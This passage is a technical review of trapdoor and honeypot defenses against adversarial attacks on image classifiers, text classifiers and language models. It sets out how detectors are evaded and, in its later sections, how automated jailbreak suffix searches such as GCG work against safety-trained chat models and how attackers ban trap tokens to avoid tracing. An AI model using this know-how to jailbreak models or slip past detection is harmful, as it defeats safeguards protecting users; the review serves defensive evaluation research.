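Bryniarski and colleagues put much of the blame on perturbation waste, which tends to occur when an attack optimizes a weighted sum of its two goals. Ordinary PGD avoids this problem because clipping keeps an image within the perturbation budget, but clipping cannot make an image evade a detector.

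Their selective attack is a targeted version of the alternating steps Carlini used in 2020. The orthogonal attack also projects both kinds of step, so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other.

They took the network that Shan and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 and converted it from one software library to another. To check that the detector still worked, they ran the one-step FGSM attack, which doesn't try to evade it. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6 percent, but the detector recognized the attack images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

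Bryniarski and colleagues scored their own attacks with a measure they introduced, SR@N, which is the share of targeted attacks that both reach the target label and escape the detector when its false positive rate is N percent. If 98 of 100 attacks reach the target label and the detector flags four of those at a 5 percent false positive rate, SR@5 is 94 percent. Unlike the AUC, SR@N does not count an undetected image as a success for the attacker if the network still labels it correctly.

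They picked each target label at random from the nine wrong ones and used two budgets. The larger was the usual 8/255. The smaller was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel value of 120 could move only to about 122.5. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Attack | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@50, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 8/255 | SR@50, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
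| Orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |

At a false positive rate of 5 percent, taking turns was enough, and the projection added almost nothing. The projection mattered at 50 percent, but a detector that rejects half of all harmless images would be useless in practice. Even at that rate, at least 92 percent of the orthogonal attacks succeeded. At the smaller budget, the detector did better than chance only at false positive rates above 70 percent. Below that, it flagged a larger share of harmless images than of attack images.

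The success rate was 92 percent at the larger budget, slightly lower than the 93 percent at the smaller one. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so a perfect search would do at least as well with it. These rates therefore reflect what this search found, and a better search might find more.

Bryniarski and colleagues also write that their success rate is above 99.9 percent "even at a 50% false positive rate", but their table gives 93 and 92 percent at that setting. In the abstract of the 2022 conference version, they claim more generally that the attack reduces the accuracy of the four defenses they tested to 0 percent, with a detection rate of 0 percent. For the trapdoor defense, that fits the results at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

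They compare their 100 percent success rate with one of only 2 percent, which they attribute to the original evaluation at a budget of 0.01. This comparison exaggerates the change. The final paper by Shan and colleagues has no such figure for CIFAR-10, and its attacks with a fixed limit per pixel used 8/255 on that dataset. A rate as low as 2 percent would be consistent with attacks that ignored the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues had already reported that tailored attacks succeeded about 40 percent of the time with the repairs in place, although on MNIST. The description of all four defenses as "previously-unbroken" can apply only to the version of the trapdoor defense with neuron sampling, since Carlini had broken the basic one in 2020.

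These problems of presentation don't change the main result. A mistake in converting the network could have weakened the detector, so Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial examples to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector. For CIFAR-10, the attack took only a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

The other three defenses in the paper detect attacks in different ways, and the trapdoor defense was the weakest of the four at the smaller budget. The attack on it reached an SR@50 of 93 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the next weakest, which looks for images whose label changes easily when the decision boundary shifts. The comparison is rough because the defenses use different networks and one uses a different dataset. The selective attack worked much better than the orthogonal one against a detector that reads activations through a second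 trained network, with an SR@5 of 83 percent against 37 percent, so Bryniarski and colleagues warn others not to apply their attack blindly to new defenses.

### The combination left untested

This test did not cover everything Shan and colleagues had proposed. In the version Bryniarski and colleagues describe, the defender ignores the same fixed, randomly chosen set of neurons when creating signatures and when checking images. They don't state the size of this set. They also gave the attacker direct access to the detector, whereas Shan and colleagues assume that the defender keeps it secret. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the trapdoors as five small squares for each label, which matches the ordinary design with a single trapdoor per label.

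A defender could instead plant many trapdoors per label and draw a new secret subset of neurons for each query. Neither paper reports testing this on CIFAR-10. This defense would be harder to attack in one respect, because the random draw happens after the attacker submits an image, so nobody can work it out from the network's weights.

A fair test would still tell the attacker how the defender makes the draws. Athalye and colleagues used this standard in 2018, when they assumed that an attacker knows the probabilities behind a defense's random choices but not their outcomes. Applied to trapdoors, the attacker would look for an image that solves

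$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_j\,\cos\left(g_T(x'),S_{j,T}\right)\right]\quad\text{with}\quad F_\theta(x')=y_t,\;\;\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Here $T$ is a random subset of neurons, and the subscript $T$ means only those neurons are used. $S_j$ is the signature of the label's $j$th trapdoor, or the attacker's estimate of it. The maximum selects the trapdoor that the image resembles most, and averaging over many draws of $T$ prevents the search from relying on a few neurons.

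The calculation with 26 neurons suggests that this attack would often succeed, because if the attacker spreads the change across the layer, a low similarity over the whole layer usually means a low similarity over a random part of it. The 2021 results also suggest this, since most of the attack images resembled the trapdoor less than a typical harmless image did and so had some margin. But Bryniarski and colleagues measured that margin on a subset of neurons that the attacker could read. How much of it would remain on unseen subsets, with several trapdoors to avoid at once, is an open question.

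Fresh draws also give an attacker repeated chances with the same image. Suppose the detector flags an image in 60 percent of draws. An attacker who submits it five times has a 92 percent chance ($1-0.6^5$) of getting it through at least once. To prevent this, the defender would have to act on the first alarm, for instance by blocking the account, which would also block some harmless users.

### How later papers describe the defense

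*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), by Chattopadhyay, Basit and two colleagues, covers the trapdoor defense but cites neither Carlini's attack nor the one by Bryniarski and colleagues. Its account closely follows the abstract of the original paper. They write that trapdoored networks accurately detect state-of-the-art attacks, and they mention "significant results" on robustness against customized attacks. Their table of defenses lists the trapdoor defense's best performance as rejecting adversarial samples.

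The omission is partly due to the original abstract, which still presents the tests against customized attacks as evidence of robustness. Someone who reads only the abstract would not learn that the basic design had failed. The problem also extends beyond trapdoors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe MagNet, another detector, in similarly favorable terms, although tailored attacks had defeated it years earlier.

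*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) makes a different kind of mistake, misstating what two trapdoor defenses are for. The paper is about model extraction, in which someone sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. In an appendix on related work, Dai and Dong write that Shan and colleagues plant triggers that make a stolen copy misclassify inputs once somebody deploys it. The trapdoor defense has no such purpose. Shan and colleagues did test an attacker who trains a substitute network, but only to see whether their detector would catch the adversarial examples made on it. Dai and Dong also describe DARCY, a 2021 trapdoor defense, as a way to prove that someone has copied a model, although its designers built it to detect attacks on text classifiers.

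## How did similar traps fare in text classifiers and in other image models?

Like pixel trapdoors, these traps worked best against attackers who ignored them. A text defense called DARCY caught at least 95 percent of ordinary attacks, but in 2024 a tailored attack cut its detection rate on one type of network to below 10 percent. The tests of two image defenses, attractors and HoneyModels, were run by their own designers and did not include the kind of attack that broke trapdoors.

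### Words as trapdoors

A universal trigger is a short phrase that makes a text classifier give a chosen wrong label to almost any text that contains it. In an example from *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020), adding "zoning zoombie" to the start of "this movie is awesome" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. On movie reviews, two-word triggers cut a convolutional network's accuracy to below 2 percent.

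To find a trigger $S$ for the target label $y_t$, the attacker takes many texts $x_i$ with other labels and solves

$$\min_S\; -\sum_i \ln F_\theta(S\oplus x_i)_{y_t},$$

where $\oplus$ joins the phrase to the text and the subscript selects the probability of $y_t$. Words can't change by small steps as pixels can, but the network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of a trigger word, then looks for vocabulary words that should lower the loss most. The search usually starts from "the the the" and replaces words until the loss stops falling.

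A trap is well suited to this kind of attack because the same phrase has to work on every text. The defender needs to mislead only one search for each label, whereas an image attack runs a new search for every image. The search can also find the planted word itself, because swapping one word for another has no limit like the 8/255 that generally kept the pixel attacks from reproducing the full trapdoor pattern.

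To choose trapdoor words for DARCY, the defender first trains the classifier for one pass through the data and averages its last-layer outputs for each label. Then, for each label in turn, the defender collects candidate words whose embeddings are close to those of the label's existing trapdoors and far from those of other labels' trapdoors. From a random sample of these candidates, the defender picks the word that moves the outputs for texts with other labels furthest from those labels' averages. Repeating this selection $K$ times gives each label $K$ trapdoors. Le and colleagues also tried choosing words at random, but the classifier sometimes failed to learn those words well.

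The defender adds the chosen words to training texts, gives these texts the protected label, and trains on them along with the originals, much as with pixel trapdoors. To detect attacks, Le and colleagues train a second, small network that uses the classifier's last-layer output to estimate whether the text contains a trigger, rather than comparing activations with a stored signature. One network covers all the trapdoors, so the defender doesn't have to calibrate a threshold for each. It can also detect triggers that are similar to a trapdoor word but not identical, which a plain text search would miss.

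Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets with three classifiers: a recurrent network (RNN), a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. With five trapdoors per label, DARCY detected between 95.4 and 100 percent of ordinary triggers. The false positive rate was below 2 percent in seven of the twelve cases, but reached 11 percent for the CNN on news articles. Le and colleagues write that the rate averages less than 1 percent, but the twelve values in their table average about 3 percent.

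### What DARCY's designers tried against it

DARCY was also tested against attackers who changed their methods. One attacker skipped the 20 most promising words at each step, assuming they were likely to be traps. This often defeated a single trapdoor. On one dataset, DARCY with one trapdoor caught only 1.6 percent of these attacks on BERT. With five trapdoors per label, it caught at least 71.5 percent in every case and usually more than 85 percent.

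Another attacker knew about the trapdoors but could not inspect the detector. This attacker ran the ordinary search ten times, treated the triggers it found as likely trapdoors, trained a substitute detector on them, and then looked for a trigger that the substitute would miss. The real detector's detection rate fell almost to zero with one trapdoor per label but stayed above 98 percent with ten or more. Carlini estimated a secret signature from ordinary attacks in much the same way.

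Extra trapdoors helped because the ordinary search kept ending at the same few words, even from random starting phrases. The attacker learned to avoid those words and fell into the other traps. But an attacker could keep adding newly found words to the substitute detector's training data and searching again, and would presumably uncover more of the traps each time. The test therefore shows that ten runs of the ordinary search reveal too few of the traps, but not that the traps stay hidden.

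Le and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the detector. Detection fell substantially no matter how many trapdoors they planted, and they concluded that access to the detector is the key to a strong attack on a honeypot defense.

### A trigger search that avoids the traps

Peng, He and colleagues (2024) developed this last kind of attack further in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*. Their method, IndisUAT, adds one constraint to the trigger search. The attacker records the detector's output on harmless texts, adds a candidate trigger to them, and keeps the candidate only if the new output has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the old one. Among the candidates that pass, the attacker chooses the one that raises the classifier's loss most. Peng and colleagues credit the idea to the feature-indistinguishable attack, a 2021 attack on trapdoor defenses that also relies on cosine similarity.

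A similarity of 0.8 may sound like a loose requirement. But suppose the detector outputs two probabilities, one for "harmless" and one for "attack", and gives (1, 0) for a harmless text. An output of $(1-p,\,p)$ then passes only if

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2}}\ge 0.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 0.43.$$

The constraint would thus keep the detector's estimate just below one half, where a two-way classifier normally changes its answer.

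With five trapdoors per label, the detection rates changed as follows, in percent, from ordinary triggers to triggers found under the constraint:

| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 100 → 36.1 | 99.5 → 1.7 | 91.7 → 49.8 |
| Subjectivity | 94.0 → 48.5 | 99.8 → 9.2 | 85.0 → 57.6 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 94.3 → 53.5 | 100 → 8.2 | 89.4 → 100 |
| AG News | 100 → 28.6 | 100 → 6.4 | 91.1 → 32.4 |

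The results are clearest for the CNN, where the detector had become useless because it flagged 3 to 10 percent of harmless texts, about as often as it flagged attacks. The triggers still cut the classifier's accuracy from at least 75 percent on every dataset to between 0.7 and 33.2 percent.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. On the Sentiment Treebank, the detector for BERT flagged every attack and every harmless text, so the rise to 100 percent detection doesn't show that the defense worked. It does contradict the claim by Peng and colleagues that detection for BERT fell by at least 27.4 points on all datasets. The false positive rate for BERT on movie reviews should depend only on harmless texts, yet it was 13.0 percent in the test with ordinary triggers and 30.5 percent in the test with constrained ones. For the constrained triggers, each AUC equals the average of the detection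 rate and the share of harmless texts that pass, apart from rounding. Computing the AUC from yes-or-no flags gives this result, so these AUCs describe a single threshold and can't rule out that another would have worked better.

Peng and colleagues call their attack black-box, but their algorithms take both the protected classifier and the detector as inputs. The attacker had the same access in the last test by Le and colleagues, who had already seen detection fall. Peng and colleagues report no run in which the attacker had to estimate the detector, so their results don't refute the claim that many hidden trapdoors resist an attacker without that access. They do show that adding 50 trapdoors lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 35 percent. Le and colleagues had recommended 30 per label against their strongest attacker without access to the detector.

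More recent work on text attacks raises further problems for a defense like DARCY. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) presents a search for natural, grammatical triggers, which are harder to diagnose. Such a search might pass over trapdoor words that don't fit the sentence. The paper proposes fine-tuning the classifier on texts with triggers as a defense, without any traps. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a spammer who sends texts that the classifier labels correctly but the attack detector flags. After repeated false alarms, human moderators stop trusting the detector and may eventually switch it off.

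### Attractors and the slope of the loss

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, start from the gap in the trapdoor theory. A planted pattern can work perfectly without the gradient leading to it, and they build a network to show this:

$$M(x)=D(x)\,W(x)+\left(1-D(x)\right)C(x).$$

$C$ is an ordinary classifier, $W$ returns the label paired with a trapdoor pattern, and $D$ estimates the probability that the pattern is present. On a clean image, $D$ is near zero, so $M$ behaves like $C$. When the full pattern is present, $D$ is near one and $M$ returns the label paired with it. $M$ meets both aims of trapdoor training, but an attack that starts from a clean image follows the gradient of $C$ and never approaches the trap.

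$D$ also has to be nearly flat around clean images, because the gradient of $M$ includes the term $(W-C)\nabla D$. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients on MNIST and found that the ordinary classifier's gradients did dominate. The example doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a network, and Shan and colleagues' experiments suggest that it usually doesn't.

Their alternative puts the condition on the gradient directly. A point $x_0$ is an attractor if, everywhere in some region around it,

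$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\;x_0-x\right)\ge 1-\mu,$$

where $L$ is the function the attacker follows uphill and $\mu$ is small. In other words, the gradient has to point almost straight at $x_0$.

Zhang and colleagues borrow from digital watermarking, which hides messages in images, to create many attractors. They assign a hidden message to each label and add the output of a watermark decoder to that of the classifier. An attacker who raises a label's score then unintentionally strengthens the matching watermark too. The detector flags an image if any watermark score is unusually high or low, or if the scores vary too much.

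Their main decoder assigns pixel values to the bits 0 and 1 in alternating steps. With a step of 3, the values 1.5, 7.5, 13.5 and so on stand for 0, and 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and so on stand for 1. A pixel value of 100 is then 0.5 away from a 1 and 2.5 away from a 0. Except at the very ends of the pixel range, every value is within 3 of both, so there is an attractor close to every image. The decoder's output is small but changes quickly, so the classifier's larger output determines the label on clean images while the decoder's steeper slope steers attacks. On MNIST, the gradient typically had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the direction of the nearest attractor.

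Zhang and colleagues ran 18 standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, the most successful attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection 18.1 percent of the time, while PGD never did both. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1 points. In these tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the combined network but did not know that it had two parts.

That assumption matters because an attacker who can read the architecture can remove the decoder and attack the classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which the classifier and decoder share every layer except the last, and then merged the two last layers into one. They know of no attack that separates the classifier from the decoder again, but they suspect one could exist.

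They also tested attackers who knew the method but not the hidden messages. The most effective attack averaged the gradient over earlier steps and over random points near the image, which smooths out small ripples in the loss. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, it succeeded 24.3 percent of the time against the version with separable parts, compared with 0.1 percent for ordinary PGD. Against the merged version, it succeeded 46.2 percent of the time. The separable version held up better because its decoder also uses a coarse step of 128, whose broad slopes survive the averaging, while the merged version's simpler decoder doesn't use several step sizes. Defenders who chose the separable version for this resistance had to accept that an attacker could take it apart.

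An attacker can also avoid the slopes by computing adversarial examples on a separate network trained on similar images. Untargeted PGD examples made this way succeeded 62.9 percent of the time on the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier and 59.0 percent on the merged one. Targeted examples seldom worked on either classifier, which supports the suspicion that trapdoors were not the main reason so few targeted examples transferred in the tests by Shan and colleagues. The success rate of the transferred PGD examples fell to 13.2 percent when a second, adversarially trained classifier had to agree with the first, but that protection comes from the second classifier.

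*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes giving each buyer of a model a copy with its own attractors, so that the same attack ends in different places on different copies. This is mainly meant to keep an attack developed on one copy from working on the others, and detection is secondary.

Zhang and colleagues also warned that attackers might recover a trapdoor's pattern by averaging, because the pattern is the same for every image. Carlini exploited the same regularity to estimate the signature, although he averaged feature vectors instead of pixels. Attractors differ from image to image, which should make them harder to recover this way. But Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack that directly penalized the watermark scores, as Carlini had penalized similarity to the signature.

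### A secret watermark in the pixels

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) returned to a fixed pattern, used as a watermark. A random secret key determines which pixels the watermark changes and the value of each. In the main configuration, the key covers 10 percent of the pixels, and the defender adds the watermark to 30 percent of the training images and gives these images random wrong labels. The watermark therefore pushes the model away from the correct label, rather than toward one particular label as a trapdoor does. Attacks that search for any wrong label should therefore tend to reproduce the watermark.

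The detector passes the incoming image's pixels at positions given by the key to a simple statistical classifier, without using the network's activations. Abdou and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,500 adversarial examples from three attacks. The detector therefore depends on examples of known attacks, whereas Shan and colleagues calibrated theirs on harmless images alone.

The results were poor even though the attacks did not try to avoid the watermark. On MNIST, the detector caught 54.0 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate of 14.1 percent. The abstract states that HoneyModels reveal 69.5 percent of adversaries, but in the results table that figure is the detector's overall accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 50.5 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 37.8 percent of harmless images. It did much worse than guessing against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, with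 a detection rate of 18.9 percent and a false positive rate of 76.6 percent.

Abdou and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights and its training data, presumably without the watermarked copies, which would reveal the key. They also assume that the attacker doesn't have the key or know whether the network has a watermark. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public, but by that standard the attacker should know that the watermark exists.

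They list tests against adaptive attackers among their contributions but report none. Instead, they compare groups of 50 adversarial examples from a watermarked network and an ordinary one, and find that a general statistical test usually can't tell the groups apart. They conclude from this that an attacker cannot tamper with the watermark.

That doesn't follow, because an attacker can use far more examples and look at each pixel separately. Suppose attacks on the watermarked network raise the value of a particular pixel in 60 percent of images, while attacks on an ordinary network trained on the same data raise it in 50 percent. With 1,000 attacks on each network, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would stand out. The attacker could then leave the suspicious pixels unchanged and search for an adversarial example using the other 90 percent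 of pixels.

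## Can traps catch automated jailbreak searches against language models?

Traps have caught many automated jailbreak searches, but mainly when the attacker didn't try to avoid the traps. The most direct test so far is TrapSuffix, a 2026 defense that trains a language model to steer searches toward 100 planted tokens. Its designers' results imply that successful jailbreaks fell from 53 to about 8 percent of attempts, and that most of those that still succeeded contained a planted token. If an attacker bans those tokens from the search, they can't be used to detect it, and the defense then depends on the search failing for other reasons.

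### How a suffix search works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway.

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that the attacker appends to a harmful request. To a person it may look like gibberish. The search needs a number to improve, so the attacker picks a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to", and measures how unlikely the model is to write it:

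$$J(S)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta\left(a_i\mid Q,S,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the request, $S$ is the suffix, and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the tokens of the opening. The loss is the same cross-entropy used in the image attacks, summed over these tokens. If the model gives each of five tokens a probability of 90 percent, the loss is about 0.5. If it is about to refuse and gives the first token a probability of only 1 percent, that token adds 4.6. A low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, because the model can write the opening and then refuse.

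With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the attacker needs a way to choose which ones to try. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that pioneered this approach, uses the model's gradient in much the same way as the trigger search against text classifiers. If the suffix has a token with embedding $e_s$ at some position, replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e_v$ changes the loss by roughly

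$$(e_v-e_s)\cdot\nabla_{e_s}J.$$

GCG computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary and lists the most promising replacements at each position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so GCG then computes the true loss for a random sample of the listed replacements and keeps the best. With 64 trials per round, GCG tests 32,000 suffixes in 500 rounds.

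### Planting the trap tokens

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to make every search end in one of two ways: it stalls on a suffix that gets a harmless answer, or it finds a working suffix containing a planted token that reveals the attack. One of the researchers, Ee-Chien Chang, had also worked on injected attractors. They published the paper in February and later retitled it *Snare*.

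The trap tokens have to be rare in ordinary text, so that harmless prompts seldom contain them. Two of the three protected models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, have separate tokens for "String" with and without a space before it. People rarely write the form without the space, which makes it a suitable trap. The third model, Vicuna-13B, splits text differently, so its rare tokens were picked directly.

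To train the defense, Du and colleagues generate a random suffix $S$ and replace some of its tokens with trap tokens to get a second suffix, $S'$. They then use four losses to fine-tune the model on harmful questions followed by such suffixes.

The first makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the random one:

$$L_1=\max\left(0,\;J(S')-J(S)+\gamma\right),\qquad \gamma=0.42.$$

It is zero only when the attacker's loss is at least 0.42 lower with the trap tokens than without them. The second is meant to keep the trap suffix from producing an actual jailbreak, by raising the attacker's loss on it:

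$$L_2=l_{\text{safe}}-J(S'),\qquad l_{\text{safe}}=2.0.$$

The third condition applies to the gradient. The estimated benefit of switching to a trap token must exceed that of switching to any other token by a margin, so that trap tokens appear at the top of GCG's list of candidates. The injected attractors for images relied on a similar condition.

The fourth loss exploits the way many attacks decide when to stop. They assume the model has complied if its answer contains no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". This loss trains the model to prefer a harmless answer that isn't a refusal over the harmful one when a trap suffix is present, so the attacker may stop too soon. Alongside these four, an ordinary language-modeling loss on everyday instructions helps preserve the model's general abilities.

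The first two losses pull the trap suffix in opposite directions, and adding them shows what they do together. Suppose the attacker's loss is 3.0 on the random suffix and 2.9 on the trap suffix. Then $L_1$ is 0.32 and $L_2$ is −0.9, for a total of −0.58. In general,

$$L_1+L_2=\begin{cases}\gamma+l_{\text{safe}}-J(S) & \text{if } J(S)-J(S')<\gamma,\\[2pt] l_{\text{safe}}-J(S') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

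In the first case the trap suffix drops out, and training makes the harmful answer less likely after the random suffix. Once the gap reaches 0.42, training makes the harmful answer less likely after the trap suffix instead. The two losses therefore rise together, with the trap suffix's loss staying a little lower. The constant $l_{\text{safe}}$ has no effect on training because it does not change the gradient. So as printed, the formulas both set a trap and train the model against harmful answers after suffixes that contain no trap token.

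To trace an attack, Du and colleagues compute the share of a prompt's tokens that are trap tokens and flag the prompt if the share exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to zero, so a single trap token is enough. The check takes about 0.0002 seconds.

Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary text, which would allow false alarms on up to 20 percent of harmless samples. For Vicuna, the 90th percentile was above zero, so at least a tenth of the samples would raise an alarm. For the other two models, the 90th percentile rounds to zero, so their rates may be much lower. Du and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. Their "false positive rate" is how often an attacker wrongly believes that an attack has worked.

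### Counting the jailbreaks

Du and colleagues attacked each model with five methods, using 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Besides GCG, they used Probe, which speeds up GCG by using a small model to screen candidates, and Transfer, which searches for suffixes that also work on other models. AutoDAN generates suffixes with a genetic algorithm, and JSAA makes random changes and keeps the useful ones.

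The average success rate fell from 0.53 to 0.01, or from 53 percent to 1 percent. The fifteen entries behind the second figure average 1.07 percent. The abstract, however, claims a rate below 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower.

Even that figure is not the share of attacks that got a harmful answer, because Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap token. Their separate table of traced attacks makes it possible to recover the raw numbers. Each row covers 300 attempts, 100 on each model:

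| Attack | Jailbreaks without defense | Jailbreaks with TrapSuffix | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 208 | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| Probe | 91 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 800 | 124 | 109 |

By the usual definition, the success rate fell from 53.3 to 8.3 percent, but Transfer still worked almost a third of the time. For Probe, the two published tables differ by one jailbreak.

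Tracing a jailbreak prevents harm only if the model's operator checks each prompt before the model answers and refuses the flagged ones. If the operator only keeps a record, the attacker still gets the answer. Because anyone can download these three models, an attacker can also run them privately, where nobody checks for trap tokens.

The tracing rate of 87.9 percent also depends heavily on the Transfer attack, which accounts for 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks. Tracing worked on 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four attacks, or 55 percent, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 70 percent. Transfer optimizes its suffix on 50 questions at once, so many of its 91 jailbreaks may share a suffix, in which case they amount to far fewer than 91 independent tests.

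Du and colleagues say their design guarantees that any successful suffix carries a fingerprint. The theorems about image trapdoors did not show that a successful attack must carry one. Du and colleagues' training aims for this result, but they do not prove it, and the fifteen untraced jailbreaks contradict it.

The scoring may also understate the number of harmful answers. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. (The main text says the score must exceed 5, which the scale doesn't allow.) A score of 4 counts as a failed attack even though it means the answer includes explicitly prohibited or unsafe content. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods, describes counting only the top score as the strictest convention among the papers it surveys. The rule lowers the figures for the unprotected models too, but it could favor a defense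 that trains a model to give evasive answers instead of refusals.

The harmful questions used for training also came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100. Du and colleagues describe no split between training and test questions, so the protected models may have learned to resist these particular questions, in which case they would do worse on new ones.

Still, the traps clearly influenced some searches. A random 20-token suffix would contain one of the 100 trap tokens at most 2 percent of the time, since the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. In one test on the protected Qwen, 24 percent of GCG's final suffixes contained one, compared with none on the unprotected model. The early-stopping trick also worked against AutoDAN, which tests for success by checking for refusal phrases. Between 96 and 100 percent of its apparent successes on the protected models were not jailbreaks. An attacker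 with a better test would not have stopped at these false successes.

TrapSuffix's main practical advantage is its low overhead. Two existing guard models, which read each prompt and block harmful ones, let through even fewer attacks on average, but they needed at least 15,000 megabytes of extra memory and typically added 2 to 10 seconds. TrapSuffix needed about 16 megabytes. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

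The fingerprint is useful only to someone who has the list of trap tokens. Suffixes found on the protected Qwen worked 51 percent of the time on Yi-1.5-9B, another company's model, compared with 25 percent for suffixes found on the ordinary Qwen. Yi's operator would have no reason to look for Qwen's trap tokens.

### When the attacker bans the trap tokens

An attacker who knows the trap tokens can exclude them from the search and still have most suffixes to choose from. Excluding 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 leaves 98 percent of 20-token suffixes available.

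Du and colleagues tested GCG attacks on Qwen with 25 questions, in which the attacker banned between 20 and 100 percent of the trap tokens. None of the attacks succeeded. The share of suffixes containing a trap token fell from 64 percent to zero as the ban widened. These shares may be unreliable, because two of the intermediate values, 29 and 25 percent, are impossible with 25 suffixes. It is also odd that the share was 64 percent with a fifth of the tokens banned, but only 24 percent in the other test, which banned none.

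When an attacker bans every trap token, tracing cannot detect the attack, so the defense depends on the search failing to find a jailbreak. Du and colleagues believe the search fails because training has made the loss surface rugged and full of deceptive minima. They gave the fully informed attacker up to 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500, and GCG still found no jailbreak. However, the average loss fell from 1.19 at 1,000 steps to 1.07 at 2,000 and 0.95 at 4,000. Each doubling of the steps lowered the loss by 0.12, which looks more like slow progress than a search stuck in a deceptive minimum.

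The questions were also too few, and the attack too weak, to show much. In the test of TrapSuffix's separate parts, which also used GCG on 25 questions, only four attacks (16 percent) on the unprotected Qwen succeeded. If the true success rate against a defended model were 11 percent, 25 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The result is therefore consistent with a defense that stops GCG or one that only moderately lowers its success rate.

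The same test casts doubt on how much the traps contribute. Du and colleagues trained ten weakened versions of the defense, each without one or two of the four trap losses, and GCG failed on all 25 questions against every version. Against three of them, it failed even though none of its final suffixes contained a trap token. Every version kept at least one loss that makes harmful answers less likely, and that alone could explain the failures. Du and colleagues did not compare TrapSuffix with a model that had similar safety training but no traps.

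The attacker in this test had the list of trap tokens, but an attacker without it could probably compile much of it. The third loss pushes trap tokens to the top of GCG's list across many questions, so an attacker could suspect the tokens that keep appearing there. GCG and Probe also ended on many different trap tokens, far more than JSAA did. Carlini exploited the same weakness when he estimated the signatures of image trapdoors from ordinary attacks.

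The most important missing result is how well Transfer and JSAA work against TrapSuffix with the trap tokens banned, which Du and colleagues did not test. Together the two attacks produced 106 of the 124 jailbreaks on the protected models, and most of those jailbreaks count as defended only because their suffixes contain trap tokens. If the attacks work nearly as well without trap tokens, most of the reported protection disappears.

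### Training a model to fail uselessly

TrapSuffix's fourth loss steers attackers toward harmless answers that look like compliance. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea without planting a trigger or flagging anyone. They accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers useless.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a request for help writing hate mail to a public figure, followed by an adversarial string. The model agrees cheerfully, then recommends stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and tells the user to address the envelope to the wrong city. Four automated judges rated this answer harmful, but a human rated it harmless. The researchers call such answers honeypots and released a set of 5,000, most of which current judges wrongly flag as harmful.

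Pandey and colleagues found that, without this training, models gave higher probabilities to the more harmful replies than to poor-quality ones. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal therefore usually produces a competent answer rather than the poor one a defender would want.

The honeypot training builds on an existing defense such as circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The defense treats both honeypots and truly harmful answers as outputs to suppress. An extra loss makes the model slightly more likely to produce the honeypot than the harmful answer if suppression fails. This loss is modeled on direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer to a question relative to another answer.

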